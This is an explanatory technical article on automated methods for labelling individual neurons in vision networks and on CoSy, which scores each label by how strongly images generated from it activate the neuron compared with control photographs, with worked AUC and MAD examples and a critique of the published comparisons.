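# Scoring neuron descriptions by activation on images generated from the description

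## Neurons, their text descriptions, and why images are generated to test them

A neuron description is a short piece of text that names what makes one neuron in a neural network respond. For networks that process images, the text may be a single word ("dog"), a phrase ("polka dots", "swimming shark") or a logical combination of category names. Researchers want these descriptions to find out what a trained network has learned to detect. Because a network can have many thousands of neurons, they have automated the work with labelling methods, which take a neuron and return a description. The description can be wrong, and one way to check it is to generate images from it with a text-to-image model, show them to the network, and measure whether the neuron responds more strongly to them than to ordinary photographs.

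A vision network receives an image as a grid of numbers, the colour values of its pixels. The grid passes through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the output of the layer before. A neuron is one scalar output of a layer, and its activation is its value for a particular image. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, prefer the word "unit" and apply it to any function that turns an input into a single number, including a weighted sum of several neurons.

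In convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, each layer consists of channels. A channel applies the same small filter at every position in the image and produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern is present. The literature on neuron descriptions treats each channel as one neuron, so the map must be reduced to one number. This is usually done by average pooling, which takes the mean of the map's values. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) mentions taking the maximum as an alternative but uses the average as its standard, as does most of the work on generated images. Averaging can give a strong response to something small the same score as a weak response to the whole picture. For example, a map with the values 8, 0, 0 and 0 averages 2, and so does a map with 2 in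 every position.

A single neuron may not represent anything a person could name. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Network Dissection*. They took the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and mixed them by a random rotation. The rotation destroys no information, since a later layer could undo it, but it replaces each neuron with a blend of all of them. They could match 80% fewer distinct concepts to the blends than to the original neurons. In that network, at least, individual neurons were better candidates for a name than arbitrary mixtures of them.

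### Output neurons, hidden neurons and the photographs behind them

The last layer of an image classifier has one neuron for each category, and the classifier's answer is the category whose neuron has the highest activation. These output neurons have a known description, the name of the category. All the neurons before them are hidden neurons. Training, rather than a person, determines what hidden neurons detect, so they have no known correct descriptions.

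Two collections of photographs are used throughout, both to train the networks and to supply ordinary pictures for comparison. ImageNet contains photographs of objects, and the commonly used version comes from a yearly recognition contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the contest's organisers gathered photographs from Flickr and search engines and had people label each with one of 1,000 categories. Places365, introduced in *Places* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2016), contains photographs of scenes, with 365 kinds of place and about 1.8 million training photographs. Each collection also has a validation set of 50 photographs per category, held back from training.

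The method also relies heavily on two ready-made models. One is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced it. One of CLIP's encoders turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns a text into a vector with the same number of entries. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors agree. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training raises the similarity between an image and its own caption and lowers the similarity between that image and other images' captions (*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, 2026). After training, CLIP can rate how well any phrase fits any image.

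The other is the text-to-image model, in this literature usually a diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise from images. To make a new picture, it starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, each guided by a text called the prompt. The seed is the number that fixes the starting noise. Changing the seed while keeping the prompt gives a different picture of the same thing, so one phrase can produce fifty different pictures of sharks. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) greatly reduced the computation needed by running this process on a compressed version of the image instead of on the pixels. Stable Diffusion, an openly available model, is based on that design.

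### Five labelling methods and the words they may use

The labelling methods that later studies compare differ as much in their vocabulary as in what they optimise. Network Dissection has the most tightly fixed vocabulary. It needs images in which people have marked what each pixel shows, and Bau and colleagues merged several such collections into a dataset named Broden, with labels for scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and eleven colours. For each neuron, they enlarge the feature map to the size of the image, keep only the places where the activation is in the neuron's top 0.5%, and compare the resulting region with the region that people marked with a label such as "lamp". The score is intersection over union, the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in either. The neuron gets the label with the highest score, provided the score is above 0.04. This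 threshold is low, and Bykov and colleagues worry that overlaps so small may be due to chance. A neuron that detects something missing from Broden cannot get a correct label.

INVERT, the method of Bykov and colleagues, needs only photographs with category labels, not pixel outlines. It measures how well a neuron detects a category by AUC, the chance that a random photograph from the category activates the neuron more than a random photograph from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. INVERT returns the category with the highest AUC. With ImageNet, it can choose among the 1,000 class names and 473 broader terms from the dictionary WordNet, and it can combine these with AND, OR and NOT up to a length the user sets.

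Used alone, this criterion tends to favour narrow labels. For one neuron in ResNet18, a small and widely used classifier, Bykov and colleagues obtained "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" with an AUC of 0.96, although the formula covers only 0.3% of the photographs. When they required a description that covers at least 1%, the search returned a broader formula built on "public transport" and "motor vehicle", and the AUC dropped to 0.82. We cannot tell from AUC which formula describes the neuron better, because AUC does not reward coverage.

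*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) also does without labelled photographs. Its method takes any set of images and any list of words, by default the 20,000 most common in English. CLIP rates how well each word fits each image, and the method picks the word whose ratings best match the neuron's activations over the same images. Plain cosine similarity worked poorly as the matching rule, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. The rule they chose instead focuses on images that activate the neuron strongly, and it marks down words that would fit almost any image. The method is fast, taking about four minutes for five layers of the classifier ResNet-50, but it can only produce a phrase such as "grass near animals" if someone has put that phrase on the list.

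*Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) presents FALCON, which describes a neuron with a handful of words from web captions. FALCON starts with the images that activate the neuron most and crops each to the part responsible. CLIP then finds the five closest captions for each crop in LAION-400m, a collection of some 400 million captioned images. Each word's score is the CLIP similarity of the best caption that contains it, averaged over the crops. FALCON then searches for images that resemble the first set in the activations of all the other neurons but activate this one weakly, and it discards every word that also turns up for them. For one neuron that responds to komondors, large white dogs with corded coats, this step removes "dog" and "white" and leaves "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded".

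Only MILAN composes phrases freely. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced it and collected its training data by showing annotators the 15 image regions that most activate a neuron and asking what the regions had in common. The data covers about 20,000 neurons from seven networks, with three annotators for each neuron. MILAN uses two models trained on these answers. One is a captioner, which estimates how likely a person is to use a given phrase for a given set of regions. The other estimates how likely a person is to use that phrase regardless of the neuron. MILAN picks the phrase for which the first estimate is high relative to the second (a weighted form of pointwise mutual information), which favors specific phrases over stock ones. It can return a description as specific as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects", but it makes mistakes on material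 unlike its training data. In the paper's examples, it mistook brass instruments for noodle dishes and elsewhere gave the generic description "similar color patterns".

### Why the older checks fall short

Each of these methods maximises a different quantity, such as pixel overlap or mutual information, so their scores cannot be compared directly. Finding out which method describes neurons better requires a test that is independent of all of them.

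Output neurons supply one, since their right answers are known. Oikarinen and Weng encoded the class names and the descriptions with CLIP's text encoder and measured the cosine similarity between them. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.99 when its word list was the ImageNet class names and 0.79 when it was the 20,000 common words, so the test measures in part whether the answer was on the list. Training also forces output neurons, but not hidden neurons, to each stand for one nameable category. Kalibhat and colleagues found that individual neurons could explain less than 20% of the layers they studied; one neuron responded to both mushrooms and water towers. Oikarinen and Weng were more hopeful, judging their descriptions a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen neurons. The two figures measure different things, but on either measure, a low score for a hidden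 neuron could mean that the description is wrong or that the neuron has no short description.

For hidden neurons, people have usually judged the descriptions. Bau and colleagues, for example, showed raters 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted and asked whether a phrase described most of them. Oikarinen and colleagues call this perhaps the most common evaluation in the field, but point out that it measures only the share of strongly activating images that fit the description. It therefore doesn't penalize a description for being too broad. A rater who sees 15 komondors will agree that "white dog" describes them, even if other white dogs don't activate the neuron. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, add that the top images come from the extreme end of the neuron's activations and may not represent how it behaves in general.

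The obvious remedy is to start from the description, collect photographs that fit it, and measure how strongly the neuron activates on them. This is easy when the description is an ImageNet class name, because ImageNet has 50 validation photographs of every class. But no one has labelled a collection for "swimming shark" or "the top boundaries of horizontal objects", and no one could do so in advance for every phrase that a method like MILAN might produce. A text-to-image model can attempt pictures for any phrase, so generated images can be used where there are no labelled photographs.

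Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* that new images also help distinguish a neuron that detects a concept from one that detects something that merely accompanies the concept in a particular photo collection. If every shark in the collection swims in blue water, a neuron that detects blue water would look like a shark neuron, and new pictures of sharks might reveal the mistake. The argument is sound but limited, because a text-to-image model also learned from photographs and will very likely generate sharks in blue water.

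### From generated text to generated images

Researchers have also tested descriptions of language model components on text generated from those descriptions. In *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023) studied "text modules", meaning anything that turns a text into a number, such as a neuron in a language model or a fitted model of how one spot in a human brain responds to speech. They ran many three-word sequences through the module, picked 30 at random from the 50 with the highest response, and had GPT-3, a large language model, summarise them into five candidate descriptions. GPT-3 then wrote 20 sentences for each candidate, half of them related to the description and half not. The score was the module's average response to the related sentences minus its average response to the unrelated ones, in units of the module's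 normal spread (its standard deviation). The candidate with the highest score became the description.

To test whether scoring helps, they built 54 artificial modules with known descriptions. Each module responds to texts close in meaning to a chosen phrase, such as "related to math". The full procedure recovered the right description 88% of the time, against 75% for the summaries without the scoring step. When they added heavy noise to the responses used to write the summaries, these rates fell to 68% and 46%, so scoring helped more when the initial summaries were worse. More accurate descriptions also tended to score higher. This is good evidence for the principle, but the conditions were favorable, because a module built around a phrase is sure to have a short description and a real neuron may not.

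Their comparison with human-written descriptions is weaker because the procedure had chosen its descriptions using the same score, whereas people had written theirs without using it. On components of BERT, an older language model, the automatic descriptions averaged 1.6 standard deviations and the human ones 1.0.

With images in place of sentences, the test of a description has three steps:

1. Give the description to a text-to-image model as a prompt and generate a set of images, with a different seed for each.
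2. Run these images through the network, along with a set of control images, usually natural photographs of many different things, and record the neuron's activation for every one.
3. Compare the two sets of activations. The further the generated images lie above the control images, the higher the description scores; if the two sets look alike, it has done no better than a phrase picked at random.

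## CoSy: how a description is scored against control images

CoSy, short for Concept Synthesis, is a standardized version of this three-step test, meant to let researchers compare any labelling methods on any vision network. Kopf and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2024. A user must choose the text-to-image model and prompt, the number of images to generate, the control photographs, and the method for turning the two sets of activations into a score. Each choice can raise or lower a description's score without changing its accuracy.

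### From a phrase to two lists of activations

Suppose a labelling method returns "polka dots" for a hidden neuron in a network trained on ImageNet. Kopf and colleagues insert the phrase into a template to get the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of polka dots", then generate 50 images from it with Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger successor to Stable Diffusion. For networks trained on Places365, they use the template "photo of [concept]" instead, because a close-up shows little of a place.

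The control images come from the validation set of the dataset the network was trained on. For ImageNet, this is 50,000 photographs, 50 from each category. They cover all the categories the network learned to distinguish, so the neuron's activations on them show how it ordinarily behaves.

The network processes both sets, and average pooling leaves 50,000 control activations and 50 generated ones. Together, the pooling and the close-up template can raise the generated activations, because polka dots that fill the frame give a higher average than the same dots on a man's tie. Some of the gap between generated and control images may therefore come from object size.

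Generating the images is slow. Kopf and colleagues needed about 12 minutes on three data-centre graphics cards to make 150 images, 50 for each of three prompts. At that rate, generating images for all 2,048 neurons in the last hidden layer of ResNet-50 would take nearly six days if each neuron had a different description. This is presumably one reason they score a random sample of 50 neurons per layer. However, the images depend only on the description, so neurons with the same description can share them, and the control photographs need to go through each network only once.

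### AUC and MAD

AUC is the quantity that INVERT maximises, with generated images in place of photographs from a category. Call the control activations a, of which there are n, and the generated activations b, of which there are m. Then

AUC = (number of pairs with a < b) ÷ (n × m)

Each generated image is paired once with each control image, which makes 2.5 million pairs for an ImageNet network.

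MAD, the mean activation difference, is

MAD = (mean of b − mean of a) ÷ s

where s is the standard deviation of the control activations, √(Σ(a − mean of a)² ÷ (n − 1)). A MAD of 2 means that the average generated image activates the neuron two standard deviations more than the average control image. Singh and colleagues' score for text modules has much the same form. Oikarinen and colleagues use the name MAD for the plain difference of means, without the division, so figures from the two papers are on different scales.

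For example, if five control images have activations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and four generated images have activations of 0.35, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, there are 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of a control image and a generated one. The generated activation of 0.35 is higher than three of the control activations, and the other three are higher than all five, so the generated image has the higher activation in 3 + 15 = 18 pairs. AUC is 18/20 = 0.90. The generated mean is 0.6375, the control mean is 0.3, and the control standard deviation is √(0.1/4), or about 0.158, so MAD is (0.6375 − 0.3)/0.158, or about 2.13.

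AUC depends only on the order of the activations. If the three highest generated activations were 6, 7 and 9 instead of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, AUC would still be 0.90, while MAD would rise to about 33. AUC reaches its maximum of 1 once every generated image activates the neuron more than every control image, and stronger responses can't raise it further. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) reports that AUC often reaches 1, which makes it a poor guide for choosing between two good descriptions.

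MAD has the opposite weakness, because one extreme value can raise the average sharply. Suppose the generated activations were 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 and 2.1. Their mean is again 0.6375, so MAD is still 2.13. But three of the four images activate the neuron less than the average control image does, and AUC is 8/20 = 0.40, which is worse than chance. A high MAD with a mediocre AUC is a sign that a few images, perhaps sharing an accidental feature, account for the whole effect. Kopf and colleagues therefore report both scores.

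The AUC formula as written also counts ties as losses. Many networks set negative values to zero, so their neurons can output exactly 0 for a large share of images. A neuron that output 0 for every image, generated or not, would get an AUC of 0 instead of a sensible 0.5. Statisticians usually avoid this by counting a tie as half a win.

The best attainable score also differs from neuron to neuron. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 when a concept is in the picture and 0 otherwise, its description names the concept exactly, and the generated images always show it. The generated mean is then 1. If a share p of the control photographs also show the concept, the control mean is p and the control standard deviation is almost exactly √(p(1 − p)), so MAD is √((1 − p)/p). For a neuron that detects a single ImageNet category, p is 0.001 and MAD is about 32. For a neuron that detects dogs of any kind, p is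 about 0.12, because roughly 120 of the 1,000 categories are dog breeds, and MAD is only 2.7. AUC, with ties counted as half, falls much less, from nearly 1 to 0.94. A MAD of 3 can therefore be a poor result for one neuron and the best possible for another. The dog neuron would also score just as well with the description "pug" as with "dog", an instance of the bias towards narrow descriptions that Oikarinen and colleagues found in both scores.

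The meaning of a score depends on the control images. *VITAL* (2025) presents a method for synthesising pictures that show what a neuron responds to, and evaluates them with CoSy's AUC and MAD. Its controls are the 50 ImageNet photographs that activate the neuron most, so an AUC of 0.5 is a success: the synthetic pictures activate the neuron about as strongly as those photographs do. In CoSy, an AUC of 0.5 means that the images generated from the description activate the neuron no more strongly than random photographs do.

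### Prompts, generators and the variety of the images

CoSy assumes that the generated images show what the description says. To check this, Kopf and colleagues picked 50 ImageNet categories at random and generated 50 images of each with five prompt templates and two open models, SDXL and Stable Cascade. They converted the generated images and natural photographs of the same category into CLIP vectors and averaged the cosine similarity between the two groups. They repeated this with 50 categories from Places365.

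| Template | ImageNet, SDXL | ImageNet, Stable Cascade | Places365, SDXL | Places365, Stable Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a [concept]" | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| "a painting of [concept]" | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| "photo of [concept]" | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| "realistic photo of [concept]" | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| "realistic photo of a close up of [concept]" | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

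The close-up template with SDXL scored best for ImageNet and "photo of" scored best for Places365, so they became the standard choices. The margins are tiny. The best ImageNet combination leads the next by 0.01, while similarity varies across categories with a standard deviation of about 0.08. By Euclidean distance, also used in the experiment, "photo of" was slightly better than the close-up for ImageNet too. The only clear result is that generated paintings resemble real photographs less than generated photographs do. The exact wording therefore hardly matters for resemblance, as long as the prompt doesn't ask for another medium.

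The similarities are hard to interpret without the corresponding figure for pairs of natural photographs of the same category. Such photographs also differ from each other, so 0.72 could be close to the maximum or well below it. The lower figures for Places365 could mean that SDXL generates places less well than objects, or only that photographs of "a kitchen" vary more than photographs of "a submarine".

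The generated images also need to vary, because 50 nearly identical pictures would be a poor test of a description. Kopf and colleagues measured this by comparing the generated images of each ImageNet category with one another. With SDXL, the close-up template gave an average similarity of 0.89, the highest of the five templates, while the plainer "photo of" gave 0.84. For Stable Cascade, the figures were between 0.92 and 0.94 whatever the template. Kopf and colleagues want images that are "somewhat similar yet slightly varied" and count the lower similarity in SDXL's favour. But generated images of a category are much more like one another (0.89) than like natural photographs of it (0.72). Compared with "photo of", the close-up template increases resemblance to natural photographs by only 0.01 and similarity among the generated images by 0.05, so "photo of" seems the better choice.

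The lack of variety is most troubling for broad descriptions. Kopf and colleagues took two ImageNet categories, "ladybug" and "pug", and generated 50 images of each and of every broader term above them in WordNet, up to "entity". They found no relation between how broad a term was and how much its images varied, and suggest that the diffusion model's settings affect variety more than the breadth of the prompt does. They tested only two categories, but if the finding holds generally, it is a problem for CoSy, because a prompt for "animal" may produce 50 pictures of much the same animal, and the score will then depend on which animal that is.

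### Do networks treat generated images like photographs?

Images that resemble photographs to CLIP, or to a person, might still affect a network differently than real photographs do. Small changes to an image, invisible to people, can drive a classifier's neurons to extreme values. If generated images contained similar invisible patterns, a neuron might respond to them for reasons unrelated to the description.

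Kopf and colleagues looked for this in four ImageNet classifiers. ResNet18, DenseNet161 and GoogLeNet are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and lets every patch influence every other. In each network they picked 50 output neurons at random and generated 50 images from the name of each neuron's category. They then used MAD to compare the neuron's activations on these images with its activations on natural photographs of the same category, which served as controls. A MAD of 0 would mean no difference.

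In all four networks, the median activation was slightly higher for generated images. The authors call the difference small because 0 lies within one standard deviation of the results. For the "coffee mug" neuron in ResNet18, which the paper shows in detail, the two sets of activations overlap heavily. This rules out the worst case, in which generated images drive neurons to values that no photograph reaches, but it does not show that the difference is negligible. The standard deviation measures how much the categories differ from one another, and an average shift well within it can still be real.

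One would expect a small shift in this direction anyway, because a text-to-image model usually puts a coffee mug in the middle of the picture, well lit and complete, while ImageNet also contains mugs half hidden behind a laptop. CoSy thus measures the response to typical examples of a description. This is acceptable for most purposes, but it can give a description too high a score when the neuron responds only to clear, central views of an object.

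The CoSy paper also tests whether the random seed used to generate the images affects the score. For six categories, SDXL generated images with ten different seeds, and the category's name was scored on the matching output neuron of ResNet18, with photographs of that category left out of the control set. The average AUC was 0.9984, with a standard deviation between seeds of only 0.0007, which suggests that the seed makes little difference.

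But five of the six categories had AUCs above 0.999, so close to the maximum of 1 that they had little room to vary. The exception, "beer bottle", averaged 0.992, and its standard deviation between seeds was 0.0038, compared with at most 0.0002 for the others. Its images were also the least alike. These numbers are all small, but they suggest that the seed matters more when the AUC is further below 1. A description that half fits a neuron, with an AUC of perhaps 0.75, could vary much more between seeds, and comparisons of labelling methods need precise scores for such descriptions. The experiment covers only AUC, so it doesn't show how stable MAD is, and MAD has no upper bound to limit its variation.

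### Correct names against random ones

The most direct check is whether CoSy gives high scores to correct descriptions and low scores to wrong ones. Kopf and colleagues again used 50 output neurons in each of the four networks. They scored each neuron once with the name of its own category and once with the name of a randomly chosen category.

| Network | AUC, correct name | AUC, random name | MAD, correct name | MAD, random name |
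|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 6.46 | −0.11 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 7.11 | −0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.48 | 7.74 | −0.06 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 13.12 | 0.09 |

Both measures clearly separate correct names from random ones. Correct names come close to the maximum AUC, while random names score near 0.5 on AUC and near 0 on MAD. But MAD is a poor measure for comparing networks, because correct names in the table have about twice the MAD in ViT-B/16 as in ResNet18, although they are equally correct in both and the AUCs are almost the same.

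CoSy repeats the check with the target category's photographs removed from the control set, since they fit the description and arguably do not belong among the controls. AUC for correct names does not change. MAD rises a little, from 6.46 to 6.59 in ResNet18 and from 13.12 to 14.7 in ViT-B/16. The formula predicts a rise of about this size, because removing the photographs shrinks its denominator, the standard deviation of the control activations. The 50 photographs are only a thousandth of the control set, but if they lie some 13 standard deviations above the mean, as the generated images do in ViT-B/16, they account for about a sixth of the control variance.

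CoSy sometimes gives a correct description a mediocre score. Correct names in ResNet18 had an average AUC of 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.09. Since AUC cannot exceed 1, that much spread is possible only if at least one of the 50 names scored below 0.7. An ambiguous name could score this low. ImageNet has two categories called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine, and a prompt with only that word can produce images of either.

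Scores for random names varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.23. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one random name in six gets an AUC above 0.68 in ResNet18. The spread is this wide because the 50 generated images all show the same thing, so their activations tend to be high together or low together. Drawing 50 photographs at random from the control set would give a standard deviation of only about 0.04, and drawing two would give about the spread observed. Natural photographs of a single category would also tend to have similar activations, so the generator is not necessarily at fault, and making more images of the same phrase would do little to reduce the spread.

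CoSy is therefore much better at ranking labelling methods than at judging single descriptions. With a standard deviation of 0.21, the average over 50 neurons has a standard error of about 0.03, so a difference of 0.2 between two methods is unlikely to be chance. For one neuron, an AUC of 0.7 is weak evidence that the description is right, because a wrong description can easily score as high.

The random names were also easy to reject. A category chosen at random from 1,000 is usually unrelated to the right one, so a "school bus" neuron might be scored with "artichoke". Labelling methods seldom make that kind of mistake. Their typical errors are closer, such as "minibus", "vehicle" or "yellow", and the check includes none of these. It shows that CoSy can separate a correct description from an unrelated one, which any usable score must do, but it doesn't test the harder task of separating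 a correct description from a plausible wrong one.

### Hidden neurons and free phrases

The checks on networks' responses, seeds and random names all use category names and output neurons, because those are the only cases with a known right answer. CoSy is meant for hidden neurons and for phrases that name no category, and the results may not hold for them.

Very few hidden neurons are as selective as output neurons, so even the best possible description of a hidden neuron would probably score lower. The checks don't measure how much lower.

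Hidden neurons may also be more sensitive than output neurons to how generated images look. An output neuron combines evidence from a whole layer, so the effects of odd textures in an image may cancel out. A neuron in an early layer, which detects edges or fine patterns, responds to those textures directly. Overlapping activations for mugs at the output therefore don't show that earlier layers also respond similarly to generated and real images. Zaigrajew and colleagues have since found that CoSy scores are sensitive to the choice of generator.

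When descriptions are free phrases, a low score may mean that either the labelling method or the generator failed. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that a concept may be missing from the text-to-image model's training data, and that the model may draw abstract phrases such as "white objects" badly. They suggest examining the training data or using a more specialised generator. In partial defence of the method, they argue that a description should be understandable to people, so one that is hard to draw may itself be flawed.

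That defence works for a phrase like "similar patterns", which gives a person almost no information. It is less convincing for "the top boundaries of horizontal objects", the MILAN description mentioned earlier, because a person could point to such boundaries in a photograph. The phrase names only part of a picture, but a generator has to draw a whole one, including a table or shelf and its surroundings. The close-up template, chosen for its results on ImageNet's objects, makes the request even stranger. Checking whether the generator causes low scores on such phrases would require hidden neurons whose descriptions people had carefully verified.

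The closest thing to a check on free phrases comes from work on language models. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), by Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, adapts CoSy to text. It uses the same two scores to compare a neuron's activations on text generated from a description with its activations on control text. The paper's labelling method, PRISM, gives each neuron five descriptions, since one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. To find out what wrong descriptions would score, the researchers replaced the descriptions of neurons from three layers of GPT-2 XL, an older language model, with ones written for other neurons in the same model.

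The average AUC over a neuron's five descriptions was 0.65 with the proper descriptions and 0.52 with the shuffled ones. For the best of the five, the figures were 0.85 and 0.65. Shuffling also lowered the average MAD from 1.24 to 0.52, but MAD varied so much between neurons that the authors consider most of the MAD differences not significant. The scores therefore separate proper from shuffled descriptions on hidden neurons, but the AUC gap is 0.13 to 0.20, compared with about 0.5 in CoSy's check on output neurons. The gap may be smaller partly because the proper descriptions aren't known to be correct, and text may differ from images in other ways.

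The shuffled descriptions also show how much selection alone can raise a score. Five wrong descriptions averaged 0.52, close to chance, but the best of the five averaged 0.65, as high as the proper descriptions averaged without selection.

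## CoSy's ranking of MILAN, FALCON, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT

In their main experiment, Kopf and colleagues used CoSy to compare the labelling methods MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT on hidden neurons in six networks. They picked 50 neurons at random from the second-to-last layer of each network. The methods generated descriptions of these neurons from 50,000 training photographs, none of which were among the control images.

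The methods used different vocabularies. For CLIP-Dissect, Kopf and colleagues added the category names of the network's dataset to the usual 20,000 common English words. INVERT can return only labels from the dataset, and Zaigrajew and colleagues report that the recommended setting is one label per neuron. Both methods therefore mostly return short names that a text-to-image model can easily generate images of, while MILAN composes its own phrases.

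### The scores

The table gives the average over 50 neurons for four of the networks, with the standard deviation between neurons after the ± sign.

| Network and training data | Score | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | AUC | 0.61 ± 0.23 | 0.93 ± 0.11 | 0.93 ± 0.11 |
| | MAD | 0.62 ± 1.23 | 3.45 ± 1.71 | 2.88 ± 1.54 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | AUC | 0.53 ± 0.19 | 0.78 ± 0.19 | 0.89 ± 0.17 |
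| | MAD | 0.08 ± 0.45 | 0.76 ± 0.62 | 0.97 ± 0.46 |
| DenseNet161, Places365 | AUC | 0.56 ± 0.28 | 0.82 ± 0.21 | 0.85 ± 0.16 |
| | MAD | 0.08 ± 0.27 | 0.41 ± 1.04 | 0.39 ± 0.94 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | AUC | 0.65 ± 0.28 | 0.92 ± 0.11 | 0.94 ± 0.08 |
| | MAD | 0.35 ± 0.53 | 1.05 ± 0.75 | 1.04 ± 0.74 |

The other two networks are a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and DINO ViT-S/8, a small vision transformer trained on photographs without category labels. On ResNet50, the average AUC was 0.44 for MILAN, 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.96 for INVERT. On DINO, it was 0.59 for MILAN, 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.73 for INVERT.

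MILAN comes last on every network, by more than chance can explain. In the table, its AUC is at least five standard errors below that of either rival method, where the standard error of a difference between two averages is √((s₁² + s₂²)/50) and s₁ and s₂ are the two methods' standard deviations. Kopf and colleagues call MILAN's results close to random guessing, which is fair for ViT-B/16 and DenseNet161. But on ResNet18 and the Places365 version of ResNet50, its average is more than three standard errors above 0.5, so some of its descriptions must carry information about their neurons. Its average of 0.44 on the other ResNet50 is not clearly worse than chance, because random category names also averaged 0.44 on one of the networks in CoSy's check on output neurons.

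The order of CLIP-Dissect and INVERT is much less certain. INVERT has the higher AUC on four networks and CLIP-Dissect on one, and they tie on ResNet18. But three of INVERT's four leads are only 0.01 to 0.03, and the standard errors for the two of these in the table are 0.04 and 0.02. Only the lead of 0.11 on ViT-B/16, about three standard errors, is convincing. The MAD differences in the table are all less than two standard errors, and those on the Places365 networks are negligible, at 0.02 and 0.01. Comparing the methods neuron by neuron would be more sensitive, since some neurons are hard for every method and their low scores widen both spreads. Based on averages and standard deviations alone, the two methods are roughly level on convolutional networks.

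On the two transformers, INVERT leads CLIP-Dissect by 0.11 on ViT-B/16 and trails it by 0.22 on DINO. One possible reason is that ViT-B/16 learned to sort photographs into the categories that INVERT uses as descriptions. DINO was not trained to do this, so its neurons need not match those categories, and CLIP-Dissect could use ordinary English words instead. This is a guess from one network of each kind, and it doesn't explain CLIP-Dissect's poor result on ViT-B/16.

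Compared with the scores of correct names on output neurons, the descriptions of hidden neurons look good on AUC and poor on MAD. In ResNet18, the correct names had an AUC of 0.98 and a MAD of 6.46. The two better methods score only 0.05 lower on AUC, but their MAD is about half as large. In ViT-B/16, the correct names had a MAD of 13.12, while INVERT's descriptions of hidden neurons had a MAD of 0.97. Hidden neurons are usually less selective than output neurons, so it is unclear how much of the gap better descriptions would close.

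### Why AUC and MAD disagree about INVERT and CLIP-Dissect

On the three convolutional networks in the table, CLIP-Dissect has a higher MAD than INVERT, though only slightly on two of them, and INVERT has an equal or higher AUC. The two metrics can rank the methods differently because AUC measures only how often the generated images activate the neuron more than the control images do, while MAD depends on the size of the difference.

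Suppose a neuron's activations on the control images follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Description A yields 50 images that all activate the neuron at 2. Description B yields 45 images that activate it at 5 and five that activate it at 0. A's activations exceed about 97.7% of the control activations, so its AUC is 0.98 and its MAD is 2. B's activations at 5 exceed practically all the control activations and those at 0 exceed half of them, so its AUC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 and its MAD is 4.5. A therefore scores slightly higher on AUC, but B scores more than twice as high on MAD.

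INVERT's search rewards descriptions whose images reliably activate the neuron. CLIP-Dissect focuses on strongly activating photographs, so it should favour descriptions of whatever activates the neuron most, even if some images of that thing barely activate it. The data fit this explanation, but the MAD differences are too small to test it well.

Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that INVERT may gain from being scored on AUC, the quantity it maximises. If the generated images depict the label faithfully, the description INVERT selects will have a CoSy AUC close to the highest possible for any description in its vocabulary.

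That is fine if AUC measures what makes a description good, but the test cannot detect faults in AUC itself. For example, if INVERT calls a general dog neuron a "pug" neuron, CoSy's AUC will not expose the error, because it has the same bias towards narrow descriptions. An evaluation with a different criterion could catch the mistake.

It is hard to say how much INVERT gains from the shared formula. INVERT still did poorly on DINO, and it leads on ViT-B/16 in both measures, so the formula is unlikely to be the main influence on the ranking. Vocabulary may matter as much. When Zaigrajew and colleagues repeated the comparison without the dataset labels that CoSy had added, INVERT mostly lost its lead on AUC.

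Kopf and colleagues also show four neurons with each method's description and the images generated from it. INVERT and CLIP-Dissect gave the same description for neuron 221 and descriptions of visually similar concepts for neurons 155 and 459, and both scored high on all three. The weaker methods scored 0.5 or less on neurons 155 and 459. Each method described the fourth neuron, 260, differently, and the images generated from FALCON's and MILAN's descriptions activated it about as much as the control images did.

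The agreement is some evidence that both methods are finding something real, since INVERT relies on category labels and CLIP-Dissect on CLIP's scores for how well a word fits a picture. But the methods are not fully independent, because they used the same photographs and shared the dataset's labels. Four neurons are also too few to show how often they agree. Where they score alike, a user might choose CLIP-Dissect for its speed and larger vocabulary, or INVERT because it does not depend on a second neural network that is itself hard to interpret.

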